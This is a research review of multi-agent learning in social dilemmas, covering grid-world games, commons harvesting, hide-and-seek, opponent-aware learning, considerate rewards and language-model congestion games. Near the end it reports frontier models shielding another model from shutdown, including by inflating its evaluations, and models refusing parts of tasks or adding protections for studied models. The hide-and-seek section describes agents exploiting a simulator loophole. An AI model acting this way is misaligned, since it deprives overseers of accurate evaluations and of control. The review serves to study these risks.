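Each player saw only the part of the map around it and chose among eight actions, such as stepping forward, turning left or firing the beam. The players were independent learners and used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. If the action earns a reward r and leads to situation s′, the network moves its estimate towards

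r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

which is the reward just received plus the estimated value of the best next action. The discount factor γ, normally 0.99, makes later rewards count for less. Each network had two hidden layers of 32 units.

Leibo and colleagues trained agents in Gathering for 40 million steps, then measured aggression by how often the agents fired the beam while both were in play. Agents fired often if apples grew back slowly or if a hit removed the rival for a long time. If apples were plentiful or removals were short, they mostly left each other alone. Both effects make sense for an agent that seeks only apples, since losing apples to a rival matters more when they are scarce, and a longer removal gives the agent more time to collect them without competition. The differences appeared early in training, and when further training changed the rate of firing, it almost always raised it.

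To find out whether the game was a social dilemma, the researchers had to estimate the payoffs R, S, T and P from play, because cooperating in Gathering is a pattern of behavior rather than a single move. They called agents trained with plentiful apples and short removals cooperators, and agents trained with scarce apples and long removals defectors. They then drew pairs of agents from these groups, had each pair play an episode and averaged the scores. A cooperator's average score is R against another cooperator and S against a defector, while a defector's is T against a cooperator and P against another defector. They repeated this for each combination of apple regrowth and removal time until the averages settled.

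Most of the social dilemmas in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas. The greed comes from the chance to remove a peaceful rival and take all the apples. The fear arises because two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never does. The method may exaggerate the payoff from attacking cooperators, because they had learned in a world with little to fight over and may have been bad at dodging. In Wolfpack, the same procedure produced prisoner's dilemmas, Chicken and Stag Hunt, depending on the settings.

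### Foresight, experience and network size

Leibo and colleagues also varied three properties of the learners that could each count as capability.

Agents defected more in both games when they had more foresight, meaning a higher discount factor (γ). In Gathering, this is probably because an attack benefits the attacker only later. Suppose an agent gives up one apple now to chase a rival and gets two extra apples ten steps later. With γ = 0.9, those two apples are worth 2 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.7 apples now, so the attack isn't worthwhile, but with γ = 0.99 they are worth about 1.8, so it is. When apples were very plentiful, even the most far-sighted agents didn't learn to attack, since a single agent couldn't have collected all the apples.

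In repeated games, by contrast, patience favours cooperation, but only if players can punish cheating later. The agents in Gathering chose each action from what they could currently see, so they could not recognise a rival that had attacked them earlier and treat it differently. Foresight helped them anticipate the gains from an attack, and they had no reason to expect revenge.

The agents learned from a constantly refreshed store of recent events. Expanding this store from 100,000 events to a million had the opposite effect, reducing defection in both games. Leibo and colleagues suggest that extra experience of the other agent's behaviour helps with dodging more than with aiming in Gathering, and that in Wolfpack it gives the wolves more chances to learn to hunt together.

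A larger network made agents more aggressive in Gathering but less likely to hunt alone in Wolfpack. The proposed explanation is that extra capacity favours whichever behaviour is harder to learn. In Gathering, attacking is harder because the agent must hit a moving rival, whereas it can collect apples peacefully while almost ignoring the rival. In Wolfpack, hunting together is harder than hunting alone because the agent must keep track of a partner. Payoffs alone can't explain the result, because both games can have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma.

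When two delivery firms share chargers on a street, leaving a van plugged in takes no skill, but taking turns does. Cooperating also takes more skill than acting selfishly in Wolfpack, so a larger network might lead the vans to take turns more often. But boxing in a rival's van also takes skill, and the same network might learn to do that instead.

Leibo and colleagues offered this explanation after seeing the results. Researchers could test it directly by making the beam easier to aim and checking whether the gap between small and large networks shrinks. The explanation also applies only to agents limited mainly by how hard the behaviours are to learn. If an agent can learn both behaviours easily, its choice between them should depend on the payoffs, and extra capacity should matter much less. A language model that has read many accounts of both bargaining and sabotage is probably closer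 to this kind of agent than a network with 64 hidden units is.

Two small games show that greater capability does not always make self-interested agents more aggressive, nor does it always make them more peaceful. They also show that agents can learn to attack each other without being rewarded for attacking. They can't show how common these patterns are. *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Wong, Bäck and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, found that many studies relied on unrealistic assumptions or did not generalise to other settings. The games also don't measure harm to bystanders. In Wolfpack, the measure of cooperation ignores the prey. If the prey were a person, joint hunting would be collusion, and a larger network would have made the agents collude more.

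### Harvesting a commons

In Gathering, apples always grow back, so overharvesting can't destroy the supply. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, removed this guarantee and put twelve independent learners on one map. An apple was more likely to regrow if others were nearby. With more than four apples within two squares, the chance was 10% per step. With one or two it was 1%, and with none it was zero, so a patch picked bare stayed bare until the end of the episode. Agents could again fire a beam, which removed anyone it hit for 25 steps.

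A single agent, trained alone on a small map, learned to harvest sustainably. Any depletion in the group was therefore not simply a failure to learn how apples grow. The group of twelve went through three phases:

- **Naivety.** For about 900 episodes, the agents wandered around and picked whatever apples they came across. They found no use for the beam and mostly stopped firing it. Apples remained plentiful.
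- **Tragedy.** The agents became so good at finding apples that the apples had no time to grow back. At the worst point, the supply ran out about halfway through each episode, and agents collected less than half as many apples as when they had been acting at random.
- **Maturity.** After about 1,500 episodes, agents discovered that they could remove rivals competing for the last apples, and then began to do so even when apples were less scarce. With fewer agents active at any one time, the apples recovered, and total harvests rose slightly above their original level.

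If capability means skill at finding apples, greater capability clearly made everyone worse off over the first two phases. But the resource later recovered because of conflict. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents harvested much less sustainably. Late in training, an agent did better by using the beam whatever the others did, so the only equilibrium was for all of them to use it. The group as a whole, however, did best when seven agents did not use it.

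Leibo and colleagues gave both players the same abilities, and *Fairness over Equality*, published in 2026, reports that research on such dilemmas still rarely considers agents that differ in their possible actions or rewards. Perolat and colleagues did so in one experiment, giving the beam to only one of the twelve agents. This agent took over a territory, drove the others out and harvested sustainably there. It collected more apples than the others, who depleted most of the rest of the map. An owner that can keep others out has a reason to look after a resource, but this agent took its territory by force, and the agents outside gained nothing from its restraint.

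When every agent had the beam, inequality depended on the map. On maps divided into walled regions with one entrance each, the first agent to learn to guard a region could take most of the apples for a long time. Its advantage eventually faded if the regions were equally productive, but lasted if one region was richer than the others. No agent had this advantage where regions had several entrances or no walls.

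Later experiments have reproduced the depletion more reliably than the recovery. Wu (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, trained ten independent deep Q-learners in a version of the same game. The average return per agent peaked at about 67 early in training, then fell to about 50 as the agents learned to strip the map. The return did not recover, even though these agents also had a beam and training continued for more than 5,000 episodes. The agents could see only five squares in each direction, compared with twenty ahead in the original, which may have made it harder to guard a territory.

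Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt this game and several others in *SocialJax* to run on graphics processors, which can simulate a billion steps of a simple game in about three hours. They also used a newer learning algorithm. They trained agents that all received the group's total reward as a benchmark for what a group could achieve. The table compares average returns.

| Game | Each agent gets its own reward | All agents share the total reward |
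|---|---|---|
| Harvest on an open map | 67 | 420 |
| Harvest with two closed rooms | 71 | 338 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 970 |
| Coins | 39 | 164 |

On the open map, agents with their own rewards achieved only 16% of the benchmark. In Clean Up, apples grow only if at least three agents spend time cleaning a river, and agents with their own rewards cleaned too little for apples to grow. In a similar game in *OpenSocialJax* (2026), agents built on frontier language models cleaned at first but increasingly left the work to others in later trials. So these failures are not limited to the small networks of 2017. However, Guo and colleagues compared rewards and didn't test whether network size has the effects that Leibo and colleagues reported.

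Guo and colleagues also mixed the two kinds of agent. On the open map, a single selfish agent severely reduced everyone else's returns by taking the last apple in each patch. In the two-room version, it took more than one selfish agent to do this, since a lone agent that had stripped one room had trouble finding its way into the other. An agent on the open map did better by holding back if all the others did too, so the motive for overharvesting was fear, as in Stag Hunt. In Clean Up, the motive is greed, because an agent can gain by letting others clean. Credible assurances might therefore solve the problem on the open map but would not be enough in Clean Up.

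### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, showed how far competition alone can drive an arms race. They trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world more complex than a grid. One to three hiders faced one to three seekers among walls, movable boxes and ramps. Each hider earned 1 point per step if the whole team was out of sight and lost 1 point if a seeker could see any of them. Seekers got the opposite reward. The hiders had time to prepare while the seekers could not move. Neither team earned anything for touching a box or ramp.

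At first the seekers simply chased and the hiders ran. The teams then developed a series of strategies and counter-strategies:

1. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders learned to build shelters by moving boxes together and locking them in place.
2. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls.
3. Only 10 million episodes later, the hiders learned to take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there.
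4. By 380 million episodes in total, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto it and "surf" it to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along without touching the ground.
5. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before building their shelter.

Baker and colleagues had expected the arms race to end when the hiders locked away the ramps, and were surprised by box surfing. An arms race can lead agents to exploit loopholes that their designers don't know about. It can also use up resources without ending the contest. Because hide-and-seek is zero-sum, none of these inventions increased the two teams' combined reward. If the boxes had belonged to a bystander, neither team's reward would have discouraged the agents from taking them.

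The standard network had 1.6 million parameters and needed 132 million episodes to reach the stage where hiders defend against ramps. When Baker and colleagues cut the amount of experience used in each training update to a quarter of the standard or less, the agents never reached that stage. More training took the race further, but Baker and colleagues thought this environment would probably not produce more than the six stages they saw (the initial chase and the five developments above).

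The hide-and-seek experiment suggests that agents become more capable partly because they compete, since each team's improvement gave the other a new problem to solve. It can't show that self-interested agents choose to start arms races, because the rules made the two teams enemies. In a general-sum game, a truce might have been possible.

### Agents that respond to their partners

Independent learners cannot reason about one another, so they are a poor guide to what self-interested agents can achieve. Several researchers have tried to overcome this limitation by changing how agents learn or respond, while each agent still pursues its own payoff.

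Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, built agents that reciprocate. Their main test was Coins, a game in which two players collect coins of two colours on a five-by-five board. A player gets 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. When two ordinary self-interested learners play, both take every coin they can. On average, half the coins each takes are the other's colour, so each loses as many points as it gains and scores about zero.

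The reciprocating agent is a version of tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Copying a move makes little sense on a board where the players are in different places, so the agent works as follows:

1. Before meeting its partner, it learns two ways of playing by practising against itself. One maximises the players' combined score, and the other maximises only its own.
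2. It starts by playing cooperatively. Whenever the partner departs from cooperative play, the agent simulates the rest of the game with and without the departure to estimate how much the partner gained.
3. It keeps a running total of these gains. Once the total passes a threshold, it switches to selfish play for long enough to cost the partner more than it gained.
4. It then returns to cooperation.

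Lerer and Peysakhovich compared this agent in Coins with agents that always cooperate or always defect.

| Strategy | Score when playing a copy of itself | Score against a defector, compared with defecting | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Reciprocate | 63 | −16 | 33 |

Only the reciprocating agent made it worthwhile for its partner to cooperate. A new self-interested learner trained against it learned to cooperate, while one trained against an unconditional cooperator learned to exploit that agent. An agent that defected permanently after its partner departed in any way from the agent's own idea of cooperation did no better than a pure defector, because it treated harmless differences in play as cheating.

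The reciprocating agent must see its partner's actions, know its partner's payoffs and practise in an accurate simulation of the game, but it doesn't need to know how its partner makes decisions or learns. The two agents also need the same definition of cooperation. Lerer and Peysakhovich define it as maximising the combined score, which is reasonable in a symmetric game like Coins. But two delivery firms with different numbers of vans could easily disagree about a fair split of the chargers, and then each might punish the other for cheating.

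An alternative is for an agent to anticipate how its own behaviour will affect what its partner learns. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, call their method LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ the total rewards they can expect. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as if θ₂ were fixed. A LOLA agent instead tries to increase

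V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∇V₂.

Here ∇V₂ is the change in θ₂ that would increase the partner's reward fastest, and η is the size of the partner's learning steps. Δθ₂ is therefore the partner's next step if it is an ordinary learner. This step depends on θ₁, so the agent can influence it. For example, an agent that cooperates only with cooperators makes cooperation more rewarding for its partner, so the partner learns to cooperate more.

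Foerster and colleagues tested this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where each player gets −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. Pairs of ordinary learners defected almost constantly, averaging −1.98 per round. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and usually learned to play tit-for-tat. According to *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), this showed that self-interested agents with an appropriate learning rule can reach socially optimal outcomes in this game. A narrow objective therefore does not always produce conflict, even among agents that learn everything by trial and error.

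The method requires much more knowledge of the partner than reciprocation does. A LOLA agent needs the partner's payoffs, learning rate and exact policy parameters, or at least an estimate of them. In Coins, agents with access to each other's parameters took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. When they had to estimate the parameters from behaviour, this fell to about 60%, not far above the 50% expected from agents that ignore colour. Rival firms are unlikely to share their models' parameters, so the lower figure probably better indicates how well this version of the method would work between their agents. More capable agents might make better estimates but also be harder to model.

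LOLA agents also assume that their partners are ordinary learners. When this was true in the prisoner's dilemma, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and its partner −1.54. Both did better than two ordinary learners, but the LOLA agent gained more. When both agents use LOLA, each has the wrong model of the other. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape its partner's learning without having to adapt in return. According to *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018), this can cause learning to fail, as both agents push ahead expecting the other to give way.

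Reciprocation is harder in larger groups, where an agent may not meet the same partner again soon and may retaliate against the wrong one. Wu addressed this by giving each agent a reputation. Agents formed opinions of the others they could see, marking them down for taking one of the last two apples in view or for firing at an agent in good standing. They could also share these opinions. Each agent's reputation, a number between −1 and 1, was added to its reward at every step, so harming others could reduce its own reward.

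With reputations, average returns in the harvesting game rose from about 50 to more than 110. When agents shared opinions with the whole group, they harvested more but less equally, possibly because everyone could then single out an agent with a bad reputation and repeatedly remove it from the game. The system needs less information about each partner than LOLA does, but it relies on the experimenters' rules about which behaviour is antisocial. It also assumes that agents report their opinions truthfully. An agent that cared only about its own reward and could choose what to report would have a reason to lie about its rivals.

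## Learners whose reward includes the welfare of others

The rewards in Gathering and the harvesting games counted only a learner's own apples, not the welfare of the other learners. If that omission causes the harm, as we would expect from the theorem about omitted attributes, then adding others' welfare to the reward should stop it. When several groups tried this in grid worlds, the harm mostly stopped, often with little loss to the agent, but the experimenters had to decide whose welfare to count and how the agent would know about it.

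### Caring coefficients

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues consider an agent that finishes its task and leaves, after which others use the same space. Let r₁ be the agent's ordinary reward for a step, and let V(s) be the total reward that someone else can expect if the agent leaves the world in state s. The agent may not know who will come next or what they will want, so it works with a set of possible functions V and a probability P(V) for each. It receives α₁r₁ on every step, and on the last step it also receives

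γ α₂ Σ P(V) V(s′),

where s′ is the final state and γ is the discount factor. The caring coefficients α₁ and α₂ set the weight on the agent's own reward and on everyone else's. A negative α₂ would produce a hostile agent, as the paper acknowledges.

Because the sum is an average, a large benefit to one person can outweigh a loss to another. The paper offers three alternatives:

- The agent counts only the lowest V(s′) among the possibilities, which guards against rare disasters.
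- Each of the others gets a separate coefficient, and the agent counts only whoever would end up worst off.
- The agent replaces V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. It then loses reward for leaving others worse off than it found them, but gains nothing by leaving them better off.

How an agent weighs the welfare of others affects its behavior even in a simple case. Suppose six agents take turns playing with a doll, and each wants to walk as little as possible. An ordinary learner, whose reward ignores the others, takes the doll away with it. An agent that considers the others' average welfare leaves the doll close to most of them, while one that considers the worst case leaves it where the farthest agent has the shortest walk. An agent that only avoids making others worse off leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would lengthen the walk for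 one of the six.

### One key and two workers

The main test takes place in a "craft world", where agents collect wood and a hammer and take them to a factory to make a box. The factory needs a key, and there is only one. An agent loses one point for each step. In one version, two agents work at the same time, and the second follows a fixed routine: it takes the key if it is available, or waits for it if not, and returns it after use. If the first agent never returns the key, the second can't make its box and loses 100 points. The first agent learns by trial and error. Its reward at each step is its own reward, weighted by α₁ = 1, plus α₂ times the second agent's reward.

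| Weight on the other agent (α₂) | What the first agent learns to do | Its own reward | The other's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

If α₂ = 0.5, leaving with the key is worth −24 − 61.5 = −85.5 to the first agent, returning it is worth −25 − 16.5 = −41.5, and letting the other go first is worth −33 − 12.5 = −45.5. The agent therefore returns the key, losing one point itself and sparing the other agent a loss of 90.

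So in this world a very small amount of concern prevents nearly all the harm, but that depends on the 100-point penalty for failing. If the penalty were only 10 points, the second agent would score −33 whether or not the key was returned, so returning it would not be worth even one step.

In another version, the second agent arrives after the first has left, and the first can carry spare materials to the factory for it. As α₂ increased, the first agent went from returning the key to carrying materials, which took at least as much effort as it saved the second agent. The two agents' average reward fell, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues conclude that an agent can care so much about others that the group does worse.

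### Protecting one's own options

An older way to limit side effects is based on the agent's own future abilities. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) reward an agent for leaving the world in a state where the agent itself could still carry out a range of future tasks. A related method, attainable utility preservation, penalises actions that change the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Designers can use these methods without knowing what anyone else wants, but others benefit only when they need the same things as the agent.

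Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues compared their method with a version of Krakovna's in a simulated shared kitchen. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the extra steps the agent takes, then the extra steps the next user needs.

| Situation | Ordinary reward | Reward for the agent's own future options | Reward for the next user's prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| An open fridge will spoil the food | 0, can't cook | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
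| The next user has a peanut allergy | 0, can't cook | 1, can't cook | 2, 0 |
| The next user is short and needs the salt | 0, can't cook | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| The next user wants to bake | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

An agent that protects its own options closes the fridge because it might want the food later. After cooking with peanuts, it cleans the kitchen but doesn't disinfect it, since it has no allergy. It also puts the salt on a high shelf that it can reach but the next user can't easily. In the last case, both methods lead the agent to preheat the oven for the next user.

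The comparison somewhat favours the considerate agent, because the experimenters told it exactly what the next user needed. But it shows a real weakness in the older approach, which overlooks harm to others when the agent keeps all its own future options. For example, a delivery agent whose vans never use the pavement loses no options by parking across it. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) instead defines harmful side effects by what other agents can no longer do, and applies this definition to agents that plan with an explicit model of the world.

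### Imagining oneself in the other's place

Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, try to do without information about others' rewards. Their agent learns in three steps:

1. It learns the value of its own actions, Q, in the usual way.
2. After each move, it constructs an imagined state in which it and the other agent have swapped places, and uses its own Q to estimate how good that would be.
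3. It trains a second network on β times its own value plus 1 − β times the imagined value, and chooses its actions with that network.

The number β is the agent's selfishness. At β = 1 it is an ordinary learner.

In the first test, a robot shares a room with a cat that wanders at random. The robot earns a point for each step it survives, up to 500. When they collide, the one above or to the right disables the other. A disabled cat leaves the room, so an ordinary robot benefits from disabling it, as players in Gathering benefited from removing a rival. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often. They learned more slowly and at first survived for fewer steps, because the cat remained in the room and could run into them. Eventually they learned to survive without harming it.

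In the second test, a robot and a randomly moving human collect nine batteries. The first battery each of them takes is worth 1 point to the taker, the second 0.9, and so on. A robot that took all nine would earn 5.4 and leave the human nothing. If it took five and left four, it would earn 4.0 and the human 3.4, for a total of 7.4. Rewards were most equal at β = 0.5. At β = 0.25, the robot took fewer batteries than the human.

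The robot could judge the human's interests from its own because the experimenters gave both the same scale of rewards. Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot may value being plugged into a wall socket, which a cat would not. The method would fail the peanut test, since an agent without an allergy has no reason to disinfect the kitchen when it imagines being the next user. Their software also had to construct the swapped state for the robot, using the cat's position even when the robot couldn't see the cat.

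### Guilt and envy

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave agents a dislike of unequal rewards, following a model economists use to explain human behaviour. In its basic form, agent i in a group of N receives

rᵢ − (e/(N − 1)) Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − (g/(N − 1)) Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0).

The first sum adds up how far the others are ahead of the agent, and e sets the strength of its envy. The second adds up how far they are behind, and g sets the strength of its guilt. The best results came with e = 5 and g = 0.05. With these values, in a group of five, an agent with 10 points loses only 0.2 to guilt when the others have 6 each, but an agent with 6 points loses 20 to envy when the others have 10 each. Rewards in the games arrive at different times, so the agents compared running totals in which older rewards gradually faded.

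Guilt and envy helped in different games. In Cleanup, where someone has to clean a river before apples can grow, groups of five agents trained with guilt did well because two of them cleaned consistently. This worked only when most of the group had guilt. Envy didn't help, because fining an agent that isn't cleaning does not itself clean the river.

In Harvest, where overpicking destroys the supply, guilt helped only slightly, but a single envious agent among five made the harvest sustainable by fining agents that took too much. Each fine took 1 point from the punisher and 50 from its target. By the formula above, fining a rival that is far ahead can reduce the punisher's envy by about 60 points. However, the group lost a large part of its reward to fines.

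Both emotions stopped working when the researchers delayed the signal. Hughes and colleagues conclude that inequity aversion helps partly because it penalises selfish behaviour long before the resource runs out.

Envy isn't concern for others' welfare, however. In a separate two-player game, envious agents pressed a button that destroyed a richer player's apples, even though they gained nothing. The result in Harvest therefore shows that hostility towards whoever is ahead can protect a shared resource, but the same hostility would be alarming in an agent that dealt with bystanders better off than itself.

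### Whose welfare, and how much

A considerate agent gives zero weight to anyone missing from its list and treats them as an ordinary learner would. If the weight on the people listed is small, the agent may help only those who are easiest to help and do nothing for the rest. In another of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' examples, an agent has to leave a mail room key somewhere for five others who might need it, some of whom can't enter every room. With a weight of α₂ = 1, the agent chose the nearest spot, which two of the five could reach. With α₂ = 5 it walked further and served four, and only with α₂ = 25 did it serve all five.

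Weights also mean little unless rewards are on a common scale. Multiplying one person's V by ten has the same effect as caring about them ten times as much, so people who report their own values have a reason to exaggerate. In their follow-up paper, *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) suggest giving larger weights to whoever is worse off, or combining the values within a group by voting. A vote on rankings would avoid the problem of scale. The paper applies the earlier formulas to "agentic AI", with a robot chef as its example, but reports no new experiments and does not test language models.

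Language models already favour some agents over others, though no one specified how much each should count. In a resource-sharing task, Cassel and colleagues varied both the model that Claude Opus 4.8 dealt with and the name it saw for that model. It gave resources to GPT-5.5 labelled as Opus 4.8 in 51% of cases, but to Opus 4.8 labelled as GPT-5.5 in only 15%. It usually said that it gave resources because doing so was efficient, and that it refused because it needed to focus on its own task. When asked to run experiments on other models, it expressed more concern for larger ones (rank correlation 0.86).

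Even with the right weights, the agent has to know what others value. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest learning this by observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, and warn that an agent with wrong estimates may do harm while its designers believe it is considerate. Observation can miss needs that people have stopped acting on. For example, if a wheelchair user has given up on a street because vans always block it, an agent watching the street will see no sign that she needs it.

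An agent's effects on what others know matter too, since a returned key is useless to someone who doesn't know where it is. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) extends the approach to some effects on knowledge and belief, but describes the general problem as unsolved.

### Help that gets in the way

In another grid world, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses the second agent's garden. The second agent loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. The first agent gives the third agent's welfare the same weight as its own. If it gives the second agent's welfare no weight, it walks through the garden. With a weight of 1, it walks around. With a weight of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which also forces the third agent to take the longer path.

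If the third agent would have crossed the garden once, the fence saves the owner 20 points. With a weight of 10, that counts as 200, which easily justifies giving up 50. But if everyone's points count equally, the three agents together lose at least 30. The more an agent can do, the more ways it has to help one person by harming another. These grid-world studies varied the weight on others but not the agent's capability, so they can't show how quickly this problem grows as capability increases.

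A considerate agent may also put off finishing its task, because it is penalized for the state it leaves behind only when it finishes. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen if finishing is always possible, every step gives negative reward and the agent doesn't discount the future. The proof doesn't cover agents that earn positive reward as they work.

An agent that cares about other AI systems could interfere with human oversight of them. Cassel and colleagues note that monitoring, modification and shutdown might count as harms to an AI system, which would give such an agent a motive to shield it. They cite *Peer Preservation*, a 2026 study in which all eight frontier models tested acted to protect another model from shutdown, for instance by inflating its evaluations. In Cassel and colleagues' own experiments, some models refused parts of a task or added protections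 for the models they were studying, but none secretly sabotaged the research.

### Meeting a selfish agent

The craft world experiments did not test whether others can exploit a considerate agent, because the second worker always returned the key. An agent with α₂ above 1 lets its partner go first, so a selfish partner could leave with the key. Hughes and colleagues describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable", since guilt worked in Cleanup only when most of the group had it.

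Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, measured the problem with copies of Qwen-2.5-7B, a small language model. In each round of the game, two players divide ten coins. Each player sees only its own hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands determine which player gets 10 points per coin and which gets 1. The players exchange messages, then each says how many coins it wants. They do best by telling the truth and giving all the coins to the player they are worth more to, which earns each player about 50 points a round on average. If both always demand every coin, they split the coins and average 27.5 points each.

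The researchers trained some copies on their own reward and others on the sum of both players' rewards.

| Agent trained on | Its score against an agent trained on the sum | Its score against an agent trained on its own reward |
|---|---|---|
| The sum of rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| Its own reward | 50.6 | 27.5 |

An agent gains only 0.7 points by being selfish when the other agent is considerate, but it loses 10 points by being considerate when the other is selfish. In the terms used for the Stag Hunt, the motive to defect is almost entirely fear, so a firm choosing between these agents might pick the considerate one if it could be confident that its rivals would do the same.

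A considerate agent that is exploited by a selfish one may still be meeting its own objective. Together they earn 68.1, more than the 55 that two selfish agents earn, so a considerate agent that counts both rewards equally has no reason to turn selfish. But its owner gets only 17.5 and may well want it to be selfish.

Piche and colleagues also trained agents with a method that leads them to reciprocate, like the tit-for-tat agents in Coins. These agents averaged 41.6 with one another and narrowly lost to selfish agents, 26.2 to 30.0. The training needs information about the other player's rewards, although the finished agent doesn't. Across their experiments, two of the eight training runs still settled into greedy play. Since bystanders can't retaliate, an agent could in principle reciprocate with rivals and give bystanders' welfare a fixed weight, but none of these experiments tested that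 combination.

### Does the training carry over?

A grid-world agent that learns to return a key has learned nothing about chargers or pavements, but language models might generalise further. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) fine-tuned a model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with explicit moral rewards, based either on the consequences for both players (utilitarian) or on the action itself (deontological). The training could undo a selfish strategy the model had learned earlier. Some of the moral strategies also transferred to other games, but these had the same simple form, so the transfer was narrow.

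*Pedagogical Games*, a 2026 paper, fine-tuned language models only on numerical games, with no moral language, and then tested them in unrelated interactive environments. Harmful actions fell by up to 35%, but only when the training game was a repeated public goods game, in which members of a group contribute to something they all share. Two-player games of reciprocity did not produce the improvement. The training game's difficulty also had to match the model's capability, so a game that works for one model may not work for a more capable one.

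## Language-model agents competing for limited capacity

An agent that cares about others can still get in their way if it can't tell what they are about to do. The standard model of this problem is a congestion game, in which N agents decide separately and at the same time whether to use a resource that can serve only C of them. If more than C try, the resource is overloaded, and if fewer try, some capacity is wasted. The best-known version, by the economist Brian Arthur, is about a bar that people enjoy only when it isn't too crowded.

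### Why identical reasoning fails

Suppose four vans could each go to the same site, which has two chargers. If each van's choice is made by a fair coin flip, two go on average, but three or four go 31% of the time and overload the site.

Now suppose all four vans follow the same rule and go only if the site was quiet the day before. After a quiet day, all four turn up and two can't charge. The next day, all four stay away and both chargers stand idle. Turnout still averages two vans a day, but it is always four or zero. The rule would work well if only one van used it.

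Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, give a formula for this effect. If each agent goes with probability p, and the correlation between any two agents' choices is ρ, the variance of demand is

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

For the four vans, the variance is 1 if they choose independently and 4 if they always choose alike. In a group of 100 agents, even a correlation of 0.1 makes the variance almost eleven times as large as it would be if they chose independently.

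Language models can produce this kind of swing. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave sixteen agents one job each and a choice of two servers, one that could take six jobs per round and one that could take two. The agents all ran on GPT-6 Luna and saw how many requests each server had received in the previous round. In all twelve groups, all sixteen agents first chose the larger server. The ten whose jobs didn't fit then all switched to the smaller one, and the eight still waiting after that all switched back. Jobs finished sooner when the experimenters hid the request counts.

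### Johnson's five populations

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied groups of seven agents competing for between one and six places. The agents used small language models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families. In each round, a model saw a list of how many agents had tried to use the resource recently and predicted the next number. Outside code used this prediction to calculate f, the model's probability that demand would not exceed capacity. The agent then went with probability

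pf + (1 − p)(1 − f),

where p is the agent's "disposition". An agent with p = 1 follows its model's forecast, and one with p = 0 does the opposite, so it tends to go when the model expects a crowd. Agents scored +1 for going when there was room or for staying away from an overload, and −1 otherwise.

Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

| Level | Models | Dispositions adapt to rewards | Agents form groups | Source of results |
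|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identical | No | No | Calculation |
| 2 | Identical | Yes | No | Calculation |
| 3 | Diverse | No | No | Simulation |
| 4 | Diverse | Yes | No | Simulation |
| 5 | Diverse | Yes | Yes | Simulation |

Each simulation had 20 runs of 500 rounds, with a different random seed for each run. When places were scarce, level 1 had the fewest overloads and level 2 the most, and levels 4 and 5 also overloaded often. When places were plentiful, levels 4 and 5 did best and almost never overloaded. The curves crossed where capacity was about half the number of agents (C/N ≈ 0.5), and Johnson found the same crossover in groups of 11 and 15.

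Grouping helped when places were scarce. The seven agents typically split into two opposing blocs of three, with one agent in neither, so all seven rarely arrived together. When places were plentiful, grouping made overloads slightly more common.

With a single place (C = 1) at level 5, there was an overload in 91.5% of rounds, yet the agents that tended to follow their forecasts won 84.2% of the time. They won mostly by staying away from overloads, which also counts as a win. Only 8.5% of rounds had no overload, so at least 76 of the 84 percentage points must have come from staying away. Hardly anyone got the resource, so the high win rate doesn't show that a few agents prospered at everyone else's expense. The agents that crowded in were mostly those set to do the opposite of what their forecasts implied.

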